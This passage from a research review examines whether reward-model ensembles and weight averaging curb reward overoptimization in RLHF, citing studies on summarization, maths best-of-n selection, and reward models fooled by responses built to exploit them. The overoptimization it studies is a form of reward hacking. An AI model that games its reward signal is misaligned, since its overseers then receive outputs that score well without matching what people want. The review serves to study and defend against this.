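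In summarization, a policy trained against a reward model with averaged weights won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, according to the evaluator. The averaged model is the same size as the single one, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger reward model, although producing the averaged model takes several training runs. Averaging up to ten models raised the peak of the evaluator's reward during reinforcement learning and delayed its later collapse, but didn't prevent it.

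Ramé and colleagues also explain that averaging scores does little against label noise because each member memorizes the wrong labels, and the average reproduces them. Averaging the members' weights keeps mainly what the runs have in common, and since each run memorizes differently, less of the memorization remains. A posterior mean also discounts noisy labels, so averaged weights may be closer to a posterior mean in this respect. But how much they discount depends on how the runs happen to differ, not on a prior and a noise level.

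Weight averaging doesn't remove preferences that all the members have learned. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a weight-averaged reward model scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and the bias became more common under both PPO and best-of-n.

Another way to save money is to give each member only a small set of weights of its own. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

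W′ = W + A₁A₂.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A₁ and A₂ together have about 65,000 entries, or 0.4% as many. Ten members add only 4% to the size of the matrix, so a single fully trained model is already a comparison of nearly equal size. The members also share nearly all their weights, which makes shared errors more likely.

More recent work often uses ensembles as a baseline. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compares its method with five-member ensembles under all three rules and with a weight average of six models. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) includes an ensemble among its baselines.

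### A test with checkable answers

The most recent direct test is Afrin and Shihab's, described earlier, which uses school mathematics problems and needs no gold model. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote the 32 answers to each problem, and the researchers selected among them with every combination of five reward models. The reward models came from three model families, so they were more varied than the members of a deep ensemble.

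Choosing answers by the mean of all five models gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems. The highest possible score was 36.7%, because the other problems had no correct answer among the 32 candidates. The minimum and the variance penalty each scored 10.8%, and the individual model that did best on separate data scored 7.5%. None of these three differences from the mean was statistically clear.

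So the plain mean was competitive with more cautious rules, as it was in the best-of-n tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. But choosing among 32 answers is mild optimization, and choosing by the mean gave a correct answer for little more than a quarter of the problems that had one. The test also didn't compare the ensemble with one model as large as its five members combined.

### The gold reward is a model too

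Outside mathematics and similar fields, the measured overoptimization depends on the evaluator. When a gold model labels the training comparisons, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, its scores are the true reward for that experiment, although human preferences may be harder to learn. When people label the comparisons, the evaluator's scores are only another estimate of what people want, and they may contain the same errors as the ensemble's.

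Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this. They had trained their T5 evaluator on the same human comparisons as the smaller reward models, so they also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the responses. The ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, with win rates that fell as the policies moved further from their starting point.

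A larger evaluator isn't necessarily safer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit reward models. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack. In one category, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

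Two evaluators can also give conflicting results. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, scores could therefore rise under one evaluator and fall under the other.

Evaluator errors unrelated to the ensemble's errors mostly add noise to the measured gap. Errors that the evaluator shares with the ensemble hide overoptimization, because both overrate the same responses. If the evaluator instead underrates good responses because they are unfamiliar, its reward will fall as the policy finds more of them, even if the ensemble mean is right.
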